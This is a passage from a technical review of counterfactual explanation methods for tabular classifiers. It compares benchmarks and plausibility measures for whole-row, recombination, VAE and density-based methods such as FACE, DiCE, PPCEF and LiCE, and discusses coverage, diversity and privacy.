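Because every missing explanation received the worst rank, the ranks reflect coverage as well as plausibility. For example, Keane and Smyth's method never changes more than two features, but its average sparsity rank of 4.39 is worse than DiCE's 3.67 because it returned nothing for 37% of inputs.

A rough correction is possible. If a method has coverage c and average rank r, and each missing explanation received rank m, its average rank over the explanations it did return is

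$$\frac{r-(1-c)\,m}{c}$$

Only five of the ten methods ever failed, so m is between 6 and 10, depending on how ties were settled. For Keane and Smyth's method and the neural network, the corrected sparsity rank is between 1.1 and 3.4, much better than 4.39. The corrected rank for reconstruction error is between 4.7 and 7.1. Even 4.7 is worse than the average rank of any version of NICE, although the two averages cover different inputs. For the random forest, where coverage was only 48%, the corrected rank could be from 3.1 to 7.4, so the published rank of 6.67 is weak evidence about the counterfactuals themselves.

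The correction helps GeCo even more. Its average rank for reconstruction error on the neural network is 6.09, but could be as good as 2.1 on the half of inputs it could explain.

The scores from the second classifier, a random forest, do not have this problem. DiCE scored 76% with a coverage of 63%, which would be impossible if missing explanations counted as failures. Keane and Smyth's method had the lowest score for both classifiers, 43% and 40%. Coverage alone therefore does not explain its low scores, though this measure also depends on how far past the decision boundary a record lies.

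The low coverage is surprising, since Keane and Smyth reported just under 94% on their five datasets. The new datasets may be harder for the method, or the two implementations may differ, because Brughmans and colleagues found no public Python code and wrote their own.

They also ran the experiment to test their own method, and four of the ten entries are versions of it. To treat all methods alike, they ran DiCE and CFproto without access to the classifier's gradients, which made both very slow. DiCE took 131 seconds per explanation for the neural network and over half an hour for the random forest, while NICE's whole-row version took less than a tenth of a second for either. The experiment's largest gap is the lack of any method that searches the latent space of a VAE, so it compares ways of reusing real records with each other but not with this family of generative methods.

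### One answer or several

Guidotti calls his benchmark a showcase rather than "absolute truth", and he was not using it to promote a method of his own. He used four datasets about people, covering income, reoffending and two kinds of credit risk, and trained a random forest and a neural network on each. For each model, he explained 100 inputs and varied the number of counterfactuals requested per input.

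He concluded that endogenous methods offer the best trade-off between similarity, diversity and plausibility, and cautiously recommended trying them first. But three exogenous methods that return a single answer produced the most plausible counterfactuals, measured by distance to the nearest real record. These were CEM, CEGP (another implementation of Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method) and a version of Wachter and colleagues' optimisation. Among methods that return several answers, the case-based method modelled on Keane and Smyth's consistently scored better than DiCE and a brute-force search.

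The three leading methods often returned no counterfactual. Guidotti's score averages only over the counterfactuals a method returns, so a method that succeeds only on easy inputs looks better than one that succeeds on hard ones too. In the NICE experiment, by contrast, every failure made a method look less plausible.

The leading methods also benefited from how they search. The program for Wachter and colleagues' method starts its search at the input, and this method and CEGP produced counterfactuals closer to the input than any other method in the group. As the example of the ten-year-old employee showed, staying close improves the score on this measure. Returning only one counterfactual also helps, because a method asked for ten different ones must search farther from the input.

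Guidotti attributes the case-based method's lead over DiCE partly to the distance-based measure. He did not publish plausibility scores for his nearest-neighbour method. This omits little information, because an unaltered row from the reference data would have scored a perfect 0, but it leaves only one endogenous method in the published comparison. He also published the scores only as averages over all datasets and classifiers, which hides any difference between tables with many categories and tables with few.

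The methods gave very different results for one loan applicant, a 24-year-old skilled employee who rented a home and wanted to repay the money over 20 months. The neural network refused the loan. CEM, CEGP and the version of Wachter and colleagues' method found no counterfactual, even after Guidotti tried different settings. The nearest-neighbour method changed only the length of the loan, to about 33 or 57 months. Brute force and two other methods found that having no telephone would be enough to reverse the refusal. The case-based method also removed the telephone in all three of its answers, but made two, four or six other changes as well.

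Those answers could not have come from the method Keane and Smyth described, which changes at most two features. Guidotti's version pairs each record with its most similar record of another class, however many features differ. His results therefore apply to a looser form of recombination that keeps more of the real record it copies from.

In the benchmark, Guidotti also tested how well counterfactuals mark the difference between classes, by training a simple nearest-neighbour classifier on only the input and its counterfactuals and checking whether it sorted real records close to the input into the right classes. The methods with less plausible counterfactuals did better, and the case-based method offered the best compromise between plausibility and separating the classes. A counterfactual that is very close to the original record may look realistic but mark the boundary between classes poorly.

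### Whole rows beside variational autoencoders

*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compares whole-row and VAE-based methods in the same experiment. It is a software library with 11 methods, including two variants of FACE that differ in how they connect the stored records. REVISE and CLUE both search the latent space of a VAE, and CLUE also looks for records that the classifier is confident about. CEM can use a VAE to penalize unrealistic records. The library does not include C-CHVAE, a method from earlier work led by Pawelczyk.

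Their measure of realism looks at the five real records nearest to each counterfactual and counts how many the classifier places in the same class as the counterfactual:

$$\mathrm{yNN}=1-\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j\in \mathrm{kNN}(x'_i)}\bigl|f_b(x'_i)-f_b(x_j)\bigr|$$

where n is the number of counterfactuals, k is 5, and f_b is 1 for the desired class and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means that all the neighbours received the desired decision. The distance to these neighbours plays no part. The 24-year-old with 24 years of work would get a perfect score if the five nearest customers, however far away, were all approved.

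| Method | Census, neural network | Census, logistic regression | Credit, neural network | Credit, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACE, steps up to a fixed length (whole row) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| FACE, steps to nearest neighbours (whole row) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| REVISE (VAE search) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CLUE (VAE search) | 0.82 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
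| CEM with a VAE penalty | 0.12 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DiCE (no VAE) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the first variant of FACE as the strongest of the methods that account for relationships between features. On the census data, that is true for logistic regression, though REVISE did almost as well. For the neural network, CLUE did clearly better than this variant, as did DiCE, which uses neither whole rows nor a VAE.

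The credit data hardly distinguish the two families of methods. About 93% of the people in that dataset belong to the desired class, so if the classifier approves a similar share, five records picked at random would score around 0.93. In the census data, only 24% belong to the desired class, so a high score is harder to reach.

FACE's advantage there is consistency. When the classifier changes, its scores stay between 0.57 and 0.65, while REVISE rises from 0.20 to 0.62 and CLUE falls from 0.82 to 0.33. The classifier guides a VAE search, so a different classifier can lead it to a different part of the latent space. FACE returns only real people from the data. Yet the classifier placed between 35% and 43% of their neighbours in the low-income class, so being real did not make them typical of the high earners.

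The VAE methods also made more unnecessary changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues restored each feature of a counterfactual to its original value, one at a time, and counted how often the decision stayed the same. For the neural network on the census data, the first variant of FACE made 5.2 such changes per counterfactual, CLUE 8.1 and REVISE 8.7. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the many changes to the decoder's imprecise reconstruction. However, the counterfactuals from CLUE and REVISE were slightly closer to the input in total distance than those from FACE, which suggests that many of the extra changes were small.

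### Recombined values beside variational autoencoders

In July 2026, Furman and colleagues published the results of CEL, a comparison of 14 methods that includes both a case-based method and C-CHVAE. Ten of the methods explain individual decisions, and the other four look for changes that work for a whole group or dataset. Thirteen of CEL's 18 datasets are for classification. The team trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of these, and repeated every test on five splits of the data. To measure density, they fitted a normalising flow to records grouped by the classifier's decisions, not by the recorded outcomes.

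The published article shows box plots for seven of the classification datasets and puts the complete figures in supplementary material. C-CHVAE and PPCEF, the flow method of Wielopolski and colleagues, nearly always found valid counterfactuals, and these had high densities. DiCE and CADEX, which adapts a technique for fooling classifiers, produced counterfactuals with lower densities. The case-based method, which Furman and colleagues call SACE and credit to Keane and Smyth, produced counterfactuals much further from the input than the other methods did. Furman and colleagues also say in their conclusions that it had the strongest "manifold adherence".

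The two findings seem to conflict, since high density and closeness to the data manifold should go together, but they probably come from different measures. Elsewhere in the article, Furman and colleagues equate better manifold adherence with a lower local outlier factor (LOF). If they mean the same here, the generative methods did well on density and the case-based method had the best LOF.

Wielopolski and colleagues found such a split earlier when they tested Keane and Smyth's method on Moons, an artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped classes. The method's average LOF was 1.06, close to PPCEF's 1.01 and better than the 1.36 to 2.03 of the other four methods. But its average log-density was −5.81, compared with 1.69 for PPCEF, and only 10% of its counterfactuals reached the density threshold. The difference cannot come from converting categories or from having many columns, because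 Moons has only two features, both numerical. One possible reason is that the density refers only to the desired class. A counterfactual among real records of the wrong class therefore has a low density, but it could still have an ordinary LOF if the LOF calculation includes records of both classes.

Density under a flow is also the measure that favours PPCEF, which Furman and Maciej Zięba worked on before CEL. C-CHVAE's good result is more informative because the method uses a VAE and does not optimise density under a flow.

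That result may not hold everywhere. *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) compared C-CHVAE with DiCE, Wachter and colleagues' method and a new density-based method, and reports that C-CHVAE fell short on plausibility for datasets such as Moons and Blobs. Both datasets consist of separate groups of points, so a VAE search that stops just across the decision boundary might end up in a gap between them. By contrast, in C-CHVAE's original test, which also used artificial clusters, most of its counterfactuals landed in dense areas.

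It is also doubtful that CEL tested Keane and Smyth's method as they described it. On Digits, which has 64 features, a method that changes at most two should be among the sparsest. But Furman and colleagues name DiCE, CEGP and CADEX as the methods that changed the fewest features, and they found the case-based method's counterfactuals much more distant than the other methods'. This would make sense if their version, like Guidotti's, copies many features from a real record. Its strong manifold adherence would then be better evidence about copying nearly complete rows than about recombination.

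Differences of this kind are common. *Does Target Class Matter?*, a study of image counterfactuals by Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, warns that benchmarks often use different implementations of the same algorithms and measures, which makes reliable comparison impossible. For example, on tabular data, Keane and Smyth's method ranked near the bottom in one benchmark, beat DiCE on plausibility in another and had the best manifold adherence in a third, but the three implementations probably worked differently.

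### Realism judged by rules

Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, checked whether each counterfactual was possible instead of using distances or densities. They ran ten algorithms on 22 datasets with a neural network as the classifier, and explained 3,925 decisions. Martens also worked on NICE.

To count as realistic, a counterfactual had to keep every numerical value within the range observed in the data and give every categorical feature exactly one active value. For three datasets, it also had to obey rules that link columns. In a dataset of breast tumours, for example, the area of a cell nucleus had to match its radius according to the formula for a circle.

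CADEX produced a valid counterfactual for 90% of inputs, and one that was both valid and realistic for 66%. None of the other nine algorithms produced valid and realistic counterfactuals for more than 33% of inputs. CADEX does not use the training data, so this result contradicts the idea that a method must draw on real records to satisfy basic rules. Several algorithms that had access to the data performed much worse.

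The overall figure conceals large differences between types of data.

| Type of dataset | Inputs | CADEX, valid and realistic | SEDC, valid and realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical only | 1,327 | 98.6% | not among the best |
| Numerical only | 1,598 | 41.9% | 61.4% |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 59.7% | 11.4% |

SEDC's results follow from its use of column means. A mean always lies between the lowest and highest value in its column, so SEDC rarely breaks a range rule on numerical data. However, if software stores housing as separate 0-or-1 columns and 30% of people rent, the mean of the "rent" column is 0.3, but an entry can only be 0 or 1. Growing Spheres, which samples random points around the input, has a similar problem because it treats every column as a continuous number, so 77% of its valid counterfactuals broke the rules.

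Much of this benchmark therefore tests whether a method formats its output correctly. That matters in practice, but most of the datasets had no rules about relationships between features, so a method could pass while combining ordinary values in impossible ways, as with the ten-year-old employee.

Mazzine and Martens included no method that returns whole rows, recombines values from particular records, or searches the latent space of a VAE. An unaltered row would have satisfied all the range and category rules by definition, and the other rules too if the data contain no errors. The experiment shows that a method can follow simple rules without real records, but not whether methods that use real records or a VAE would do better on harder rules.

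### Support for the weak and the strong claim

No benchmark combines all three families with a published plausibility score for each.

| Benchmark | Whole rows | Recombined values | VAE search | Evidence on realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brughmans and colleagues | yes | yes | no | Autoencoders, near neighbours, second classifier |
| Guidotti | yes, but without a plausibility score | yes | no | Distance to the nearest record |
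| Pawelczyk and colleagues (CARLA) | yes | no | yes | Class of the nearest records |
| Furman and colleagues (CEL) | no | yes | yes | Density under a flow, apparently also LOF |
| Mazzine and Martens | no | no | no | Explicit rules |

The results support the weak form of the claim, that whole real rows are realistic. These rows ranked first on every measure in the NICE experiment, and FACE's scores were stable in CARLA, while those of the VAE methods were not. This support is weaker than it appears from the rankings, because several of the measures give copied training rows an automatic advantage and the real people FACE selected often had neighbours in the other class.

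These comparisons do not support the strong claim that every method built on real values gives more realistic counterfactuals than every generative model. Several results contradict it. CLUE's counterfactuals had more neighbours in the desired class than FACE's when both explained a neural network trained on the census data. C-CHVAE scored high on density in CEL, and in the smaller comparison by Jiang and colleagues, their VAE-based method had better outlier scores than both a nearest-neighbour method and FACE. Each of these results depends on one measure, but any result favouring real values would too.

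The plausibility version of NICE, which recombines real values, had nearly as low a reconstruction error as whole real rows while changing fewer features. It might also produce more realistic counterfactuals than a typical VAE search, but none of the five benchmarks compared the two.

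## Newer generative methods that model density directly

A VAE search can return a record that falls in a gap between two groups of customers because it does not check how probable its records are. Newer methods estimate the probability density at each candidate record and use it in the search. Some reject candidates whose density is below a threshold, some weigh density against distance from the original record, and others draw candidates from the estimated distribution. A VAE gives only a lower bound on a record's likelihood (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024, *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*), so most of these methods use other models.

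### The normalising flow in PPCEF

PPCEF, the method of Wielopolski and colleagues, learns the density of each class with a normalising flow. The flow takes random numbers z from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and passes them through reversible functions f₁ to f_K, which turn them into records x of class y. To find the density of an existing record, one runs the functions backwards to recover z and calculates

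$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(z)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right|$$

where z₍ₖ₋₁₎ is the input of fₖ. Each determinant measures how much a function stretches the space around that point. Stretching spreads the same probability over a larger volume, so it lowers the density. Training adjusts the functions to give the training records as high a density as possible.

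Suppose the bank fits a flow to the incomes of approved customers and learns the single function x = 50 + 10z. An income of 50 thousand corresponds to z = 0, where log p(z) is −0.92. The function stretches z tenfold, so the income's log-density is −0.92 − log 10 = −3.22. An income of 80 thousand corresponds to z = 3 and has a log-density of −7.72.

A flow can also learn how columns depend on each other. Wielopolski and colleagues use a type that shifts and scales each column by amounts that depend on the columns before it. If the bank's flow had learned that 24-year-olds have worked for about three years, with a spread of two years, then 14 years would lie 5.5 spreads from the centre, and the density there would be nearly four million times lower than at the centre. The search would almost certainly avoid the employee who started work at ten. But because the density is smooth, the flow could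 still accept nine years, one more than the employment rule allows.

### Validity and density in PPCEF's objective

PPCEF looks for the record x′ that minimises

$$d(x_0,x')+\lambda\,(\ell_v+\ell_p)$$

$$\ell_v=\max\bigl(0.5+\epsilon-p_d(y'\mid x'),\,0\bigr),\qquad \ell_p=\max\bigl(\delta-p(x'\mid y'),\,0\bigr)$$

where x₀ is the input, p_d(y′|x′) is the probability the classifier gives the desired class, ε is a small margin and δ is the density threshold. With more than two classes, the highest probability of any other class replaces 0.5.

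The validity term ℓ_v drops to zero once the classifier slightly favours the desired class, and the density term ℓ_p drops to zero once the record's density reaches the threshold. As long as either term is positive, a large λ makes it outweigh the distance. When both are zero, only the distance affects the objective, so the search tends to settle on a record that barely meets both conditions.

In the income example, the threshold, which is the median density of the training records, would admit only incomes between 43.3 and 56.7 thousand.

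PPCEF's search starts at the input and changes the record by gradient descent while the flow stays fixed, so it works only with classifiers that have a gradient. An older method by Artelt and Hammer imposed the same kind of threshold as a strict constraint and modelled density with a mixture of Gaussians. In Wielopolski and colleagues' tests on HELOC, which has 23 features, the older method found no counterfactuals, while PPCEF found one for every input.

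The results depend on both λ and the loss ℓ_v. With λ = 1, fewer than half of the counterfactuals were valid on the two datasets used to test this setting. With λ = 100, the value used in the main experiments, practically all were. Replacing ℓ_v with cross-entropy, a common loss that keeps rewarding higher confidence after the decision has changed, moved the counterfactuals further from the input on all seven datasets and more than doubled the distance on three.

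### Density models for categorical features

All seven of PPCEF's datasets contain only numerical columns. LiCE, by Němeček and colleagues, replaces the flow with a sum-product network, which can treat housing as a category. The network builds a distribution over whole records from distributions over single columns, such as a histogram for income and a table of probabilities for housing. Product nodes multiply distributions over different columns, and sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions over the same columns.

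Suppose the network divides the bank's customers into two groups of equal size. In the younger group, 90% of customers are in their twenties and 1% have worked for at least 20 years. In the older group, the figures are 2% and 60%. The network gives the combination of being in one's twenties and having worked for at least 20 years a probability of

$$0.5\times0.9\times0.01+0.5\times0.02\times0.6=0.0105$$

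A model that treated the two columns as independent across all customers would give this combination a probability of 0.46 × 0.305 = 0.14. The network makes it much less probable than that but does not rule it out.

LiCE expresses the network, the classifier and any rules as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each category of a feature has its own 0-or-1 variable, and these must add up to 1, so every counterfactual has, for example, exactly one type of housing. The user can add rules, such as that a higher level of education requires a higher age. One version of LiCE minimises distance while requiring a likelihood above the training median, and another minimises a weighted combination of distance and negative log-likelihood.

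Taking logarithms turns the network's products into sums, which the programme can handle directly. For sum nodes, LiCE uses only the largest term, which underestimates the log-likelihood by 0.09 to 0.53 on average in the experiments. The programme can still be slow to solve. With a two-minute limit per input, the threshold version found a counterfactual for only 60% of inputs on the GMSC credit data.

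*CountARFactuals* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) uses adversarial random forests. The method starts with a crude synthetic table and trains a random forest to distinguish its rows from real ones. It then makes better synthetic rows by mixing values from real rows that fall into the same leaf, and trains a new forest on the result, repeating these steps until the forest can no longer distinguish real rows from synthetic ones. The final model treats columns as independent within each leaf and sums over the leaves, much as a sum-product network sums over groups. Each leaf stores the frequency of each category, so categories don't need to be converted to 0-or-1 columns.

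To explain a decision, CountARFactuals keeps some of the input's values, samples the others conditional on the desired decision, and discards any record that still doesn't get that decision from the classifier. In one example, the classifier had rated a Taiwanese coffee as bad. One counterfactual changed the country to Colombia, the variety from Typica to Caturra and the altitude from 800 to about 1,736 metres. Caturra is the most common Colombian variety in the data, so the new variety fits the new country.

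*PAR* makes every feature categorical by dividing numerical columns into intervals, so a counterfactual might recommend an income between 50 and 60 thousand. A neural network is trained in advance, with rewards for records that are probable among accepted cases and penalties for those that are probable among refused ones. It then chooses the most probable category for each column separately. An optional local search repairs invalid results and undoes unnecessary changes.

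*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from records. The method adds noise to the input and removes it step by step, while the classifier's gradient pushes the record towards the desired class and a distance term keeps it near the input. The denoising steps themselves move the record towards likely values, so the method has no explicit density term. For categorical features, it uses Gumbel-softmax, as TABCF does, and gradually sharpens the blend of categories into a single one.

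Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, obtain a density estimate by training a classifier to separate the K real classes from uniform random noise. If s₁ to s₍K+1₎ are the raw outputs of an ideal classifier of this kind, with noise as the last class, then

$$s_k(x)-s_{K+1}(x)=\log p(x\mid k)+\text{constant}$$

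A classifier is trained to distinguish the real records of each class from noise spread evenly over the input space. Because the noise is equally dense everywhere, the higher the classifier's probability for class k relative to noise at an input x, the denser the real records of class k must be around x. A second network moves the input along a continuous path to the desired class, with a penalty if the path ends in a sparse region.

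These formulas treat every feature as a continuous number, which may cause problems for categorical features. In real data, a "rent" column contains only two values, and uniform noise almost never matches either. The classifier could recognise noise from that column alone and learn little about which values go together.

Density guidance helped Tan and colleagues generate counterfactuals that remain valid under seven different classifiers. When they removed it, validity across the classifiers fell from 90% to 82% on the census data, and it also fell on their three other real datasets. But they compared their method only with other methods for robust counterfactuals and scored it on validity and distance, so the main results do not show whether its counterfactuals are more realistic than real records.

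### PPCEF against a case-based method

Wielopolski and colleagues compared PPCEF with what they describe as Keane and Smyth's case-based method. The table shows their results for a logistic regression classifier. An LOF near 1 is normal, and distance is the sum of absolute changes.

| Dataset | LOF, case-based | LOF, PPCEF | Log-density, case-based | Log-density, PPCEF | Distance, case-based | Distance, PPCEF |
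|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 1.06 | 1.01 | −5.81 | 1.69 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Law | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.28 | 2.05 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Audit | 11.70 | 42.5 million | 54.97 | 51.64 | 2.55 | 2.04 |
| HELOC | 1.10 | 64.7 million | 28.01 | 32.42 | 2.84 | 0.90 |
| Blobs | 1.02 | 1.01 | −35.52 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Digits | 1.02 | 1.12 | 23.72 | 44.42 | 16.28 | 8.27 |
| Wine | 1.06 | 1.01 | 2.13 | 9.72 | 3.38 | 1.65 |

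PPCEF's counterfactuals are closer to the input on every dataset and have a higher log-density on all but Audit. The density result is weak evidence because the flow that guides PPCEF's search was apparently also used to compute the log-densities.

LOF, which does not use the flow, shows a much smaller difference. Apart from Audit and HELOC, where the measure seems to fail numerically, both methods score between 1.01 and 1.12, which is normal. PPCEF is slightly better on four of these five datasets and slightly worse on Digits. Isolation forest scores, which also do not use the flow, are better for PPCEF on four datasets, better for the case-based method on two, and tied on HELOC. With a different type of classifier on HELOC, LOF was 1.08 for PPCEF and 1.09 for the case-based method. By these independent measures, the two methods produce about equally typical records.

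The case-based method that Wielopolski and colleagues used differs from the one Keane and Smyth described, as also seems likely for CEL. They scaled every feature from 0 to 1, so changing two features can move a record by at most 2. The average distance exceeds 2 on four datasets and reaches 16.28 on Digits, where some inputs must therefore have at least 17 features changed. This version must copy large parts of real records, which helps explain its normal outlier scores.

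### FACE as the real-record method

The LiCE, *PAR* and diffusion experiments all include FACE, which returns whole stored rows. Němeček and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood of each counterfactual with LiCE's own sum-product network. Lower values mean more probable records. The table gives averages for the inputs that every compared method could explain, except that the GMSC column disregards one failing method.

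| Method | GMSC (254 inputs) | Census (55 inputs) | German credit (56 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE, steps to nearest neighbours | 28.5 | 13.9 | 42.8 |
| FACE, steps up to a fixed length | 28.8 | 14.1 | 42.0 |
| C-CHVAE | 25.8 | 17.3 | 32.1 |
| LiCE, median threshold | 18.3 | 12.5 | 29.8 |
| LiCE, weighted objective | 24.4 | 16.4 | 28.8 |

The threshold version of LiCE beats FACE on all three datasets, but it was built to do well on this score. The weighted version is also guided by the same network, but it does worse than FACE on the census data.

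The comparison between FACE and C-CHVAE is fairer, since neither method uses the network. The real people FACE selects are more probable on the census data, while C-CHVAE's generated records are more probable on the other two datasets. On German credit, FACE's scores vary widely, so a few unusual people may account for much of its poor average. Even so, neither real rows nor VAE-generated ones are consistently more probable under an outside density model.

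The likelihoods that *PAR* reports for its own method and for FACE are not comparable, because only its own are based on intervals. The two methods also explained different classifiers, because *PAR* uses one that takes intervals as input. On German credit, the scores look even more favourable to the new method, with 18.2 for *PAR* without local search and 43 to 44 for the two variants of FACE.

Results may also depend heavily on which inputs are explained. On GMSC, the nearest-neighbour variant of FACE produced valid counterfactuals for 98.8% of inputs in the LiCE experiment but for only 8.9% in *PAR*. *PAR* used the same data splits but explained only refusals.

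Zhang and colleagues scored their counterfactuals with IM1 and IM2, which rely on separate autoencoders, rather than with their own diffusion model. Their method scored better than FACE on both measures for all four datasets. On the law school data, for example, its IM1 was 0.89 and FACE's was 1.31 (lower is better).

These results call for caution. Records get better IM1 scores for moving away from the original class, and the classifier's gradient pushes the diffusion model's records in that direction. FACE also seems to have worked badly in this experiment. Between 14% and 25% of its counterfactuals were invalid, although it is designed to return only records that the classifier places in the desired class. Invalid records may still resemble the original class, which would worsen FACE's IM1. The experiment was also only a mild test of categorical features, since each dataset had just one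 to three categorical columns.

### Tests with a known distribution

Researchers can avoid scoring a method with its own model by creating the data themselves, because they can then calculate each record's true probability. LiCE and CountARFactuals were both tested this way.

Němeček and colleagues sampled 10,000 training rows from each of three Bayesian networks, which specify how the probability of each feature depends on others, and explained 500 decisions per network. FACE and C-CHVAE found counterfactuals for 27% to 56% of inputs, depending on the method and network, while LiCE always found one. The averages below therefore cover different inputs for different methods.

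| Method | Asia | Alarm | Win95pts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE, steps to nearest neighbours | 0.16 | 0.0029 | 0.0015 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.16 | 0.0030 | 0.0003 |
| LiCE, median threshold | 0.24 | 0.0028 | 0.0005 |
| LiCE, weighted objective | 0.18 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 |

On inputs that all the compared methods could explain, the threshold version of LiCE ranked highest for Asia and Alarm, but its lead was not statistically significant. LiCE ranked poorly on Win95pts, which is the largest network and has 76 features. Němeček and colleagues suggest that 10,000 rows may be too few to learn such a large distribution.

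Win95pts also shows that a method's own density model can be misleading. LiCE's network gave the threshold version's counterfactuals a higher average log-likelihood than FACE's (−7.77 against −8.59), but FACE's had the higher average true probability. Averaging logarithms in one case and plain probabilities in the other may explain part of this reversal, but LiCE's poor ranking on shared inputs also suggests that its density model is misleading.

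A high true probability does not always indicate a good method. On Asia, a VAE and DiCE reached the highest average, 0.29, after LiCE's network had picked the most likely of their ten candidates. The probability did not vary between inputs, which suggests that both methods returned the same very common record for every input.

Dandl and colleagues compared CountARFactuals with the plausibility version of NICE, which recombines real values. They used three two-dimensional datasets and Bayesian networks with 5, 10 and 20 variables, and explained ten decisions for each. They let NICE continue until it had copied the entire neighbour, so its candidates included a complete real row. On average, CountARFactuals produced records that were more likely under the true distribution, and it was not much worse on distance or sparsity.

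The same experiment compared two measures of plausibility with the true likelihood. The random forest's density estimate had a median rank correlation of 0.84 with the true likelihood, while the distance to real records had 0.69. A fitted density can therefore help identify typical records, at least on artificial data of moderate size.

The comparison with NICE is not entirely even. Each method narrowed its candidates with its own plausibility measure, so NICE may have done worse partly because its autoencoder measured plausibility poorly, rather than because it used real values. Sixty decisions on artificial data are also a small sample.

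Still, one fair counterexample is enough to refute the strong form of the claim. If "realistic" means typical, the CountARFactuals result is one, because neither method supplied the final scores. The LOF results for PPCEF also count against the claim, since the generated records were about as typical as largely copied ones. The large leads in log-density and IM1 add little evidence. The results also don't support the opposite claim that density-based methods are always more realistic, given how FACE and LiCE compared on Win95pts.

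These experiments are much less conclusive if "realistic" means possible. Some counterfactuals in Němeček and colleagues' tests on artificial data had a true probability of zero. This cannot happen when FACE copies a row from the sampled data. Density estimates make impossible records less likely but do not rule them out.

*PAR* reports how often counterfactuals satisfied rules such as the one linking education to age. Counterfactuals from LiCE and *PAR* always did, because of constraints that the methods' designers wrote into the search, not because of their density models. Those from FACE did in 81% to 91% of cases on the census and German credit data. These rules apply to the change from the input to the counterfactual, so a counterfactual can break the rule and still describe a real person, such as someone the same age as the applicant with more education.

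## What reliance on stored records costs in coverage, diversity and privacy

A method that returns stored rows can offer an applicant only counterfactuals that are already in the bank's table. The table may contain no similar customer whom the classifier approves, or the ones it contains may all differ from the applicant in the same way, so that the method can suggest only one kind of change. Each returned row is also a real person's record, so showing it to the applicant may compromise that person's privacy.

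### The supply of good native counterfactuals

Keane and Smyth measured how often datasets contain good native counterfactuals, which they define as differing from the input in at most two features. They compared pairs of records from different classes in 20 public datasets. They call the share of pairs that differ in only one or two features the dataset's "counterfactual potential". It was below 1% in 19 datasets, which is the source of Smyth and Keane's later statement that good native counterfactuals are rare in 95% of datasets. The exception was the blood alcohol data, with 1.5%. In the German credit data, practically all of the 177,000 pairs differed in more than four of the 20 features.

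The count overstates the shortage. It required exact matches, so incomes of 30,000 and 30,001 counted as different, although Keane and Smyth found that the share usually stayed very low when they ignored differences of up to 1%. It also counted pairs rather than people. Suppose the bank has refused 1,000 applicants and approved 1,000, which makes a million pairs. If every refused applicant had exactly one good counterpart among the approved, they could all get an explanation, even though only 0.1% of the pairs would qualify.

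Keane and Smyth's second term, "explanatory coverage", does count people:

$$\text{coverage}(C)=\frac{\bigl|\{c'\in C:\ \text{some other } c\in C \text{ explains } c'\}\bigr|}{|C|}$$

Here C is the set of stored records, and c explains c′ if c is a good counterfactual for c′. The share of pairs that are good counterfactuals can differ greatly from the share of records that have one. In the Abalone data, almost none of the 15.6 million pairs qualified under exact matching, but just over 20% of the records had a good native counterfactual once Keane and Smyth allowed a small tolerance.

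Even so, coverage on the five datasets averaged only about 11% without recombination, compared with almost 94% with the recombination algorithm. On a wine dataset, 559 explanation cases were enough to raise coverage from 6% to almost 90%. Recombination therefore removes most of the shortage, but its counterfactuals are no longer complete real records, which the weak form of the claim about realism depends on.

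### More neighbours and whole rows

Smyth and Keane's later version, which uses the k most similar explanation cases, was tested more extensively, on ten datasets with k between 1 and 100. With a large enough k, it found good counterfactuals for more than 80% of inputs on every dataset, on average almost twice the coverage achieved using a single explanation case.

That ratio suggests that the older method covered only around half of the inputs in the new test, far below the 94% it had reached on the earlier five datasets. The new test was harder in at least two ways. It used the stricter check on the counterfactual's class, and it capped explanation cases at twice the number of test inputs.

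Smyth and Keane also measured feature diversity, the share of all features that change in at least one of the counterfactuals. It ranged from about 25% on the Credit data to over 80% on Abalone, and was about three times as high as with a single explanation case. For any one input, feature diversity can only rise or stay the same as k grows, because an extra explanation case can add changed features but never remove them. The measure does not show whether the three or four counterfactuals an applicant has time to read would differ.

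The experiment provides little evidence about realism. Smyth and Keane's proxy for plausibility was relative distance: the distance from the input to its closest counterfactual, divided by the distance between the two records of the explanation case. By this proxy, giving the 24-year-old applicant an older customer's 14 years of employment would look more plausible than returning record A, because the result is closer to the applicant's original record.

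Returning the nearest unlike neighbour unchanged avoids the coverage problem, since the search succeeds whenever the table contains at least one row with the desired decision. However, it sacrifices sparsity, because that row may differ from the original in many features.

*Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues, 2024) compares a search that returns stored rows with three methods that generate new ones, with five counterfactuals requested per input. Its sparsity score mainly counts changed features. On the German credit data, the score was 12.2 for the stored rows, 1.8 for random sampling, 2.7 for a method based on reinforcement learning and 11.9 for a genetic algorithm. Generating new rows therefore does not by itself keep the number of changes low.

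The search can also fail to find a stored counterfactual when some features must stay fixed. For the most average person in the census data, it found no stored row with the desired decision and the same marital status, race, sex and native country. Yuan and colleagues conclude that synthetic counterfactuals are better for validity, but their results only partly support this. On the census data, the stored-row search, random sampling and the genetic algorithm each succeeded for 76% of inputs, and only the reinforcement learning method did better, with 96.5%. Their plausibility figures are hard to trust because they put the stored rows at an average distance of 8 or 13 from the nearest real record, when a copy of a real record should have a distance of 0.

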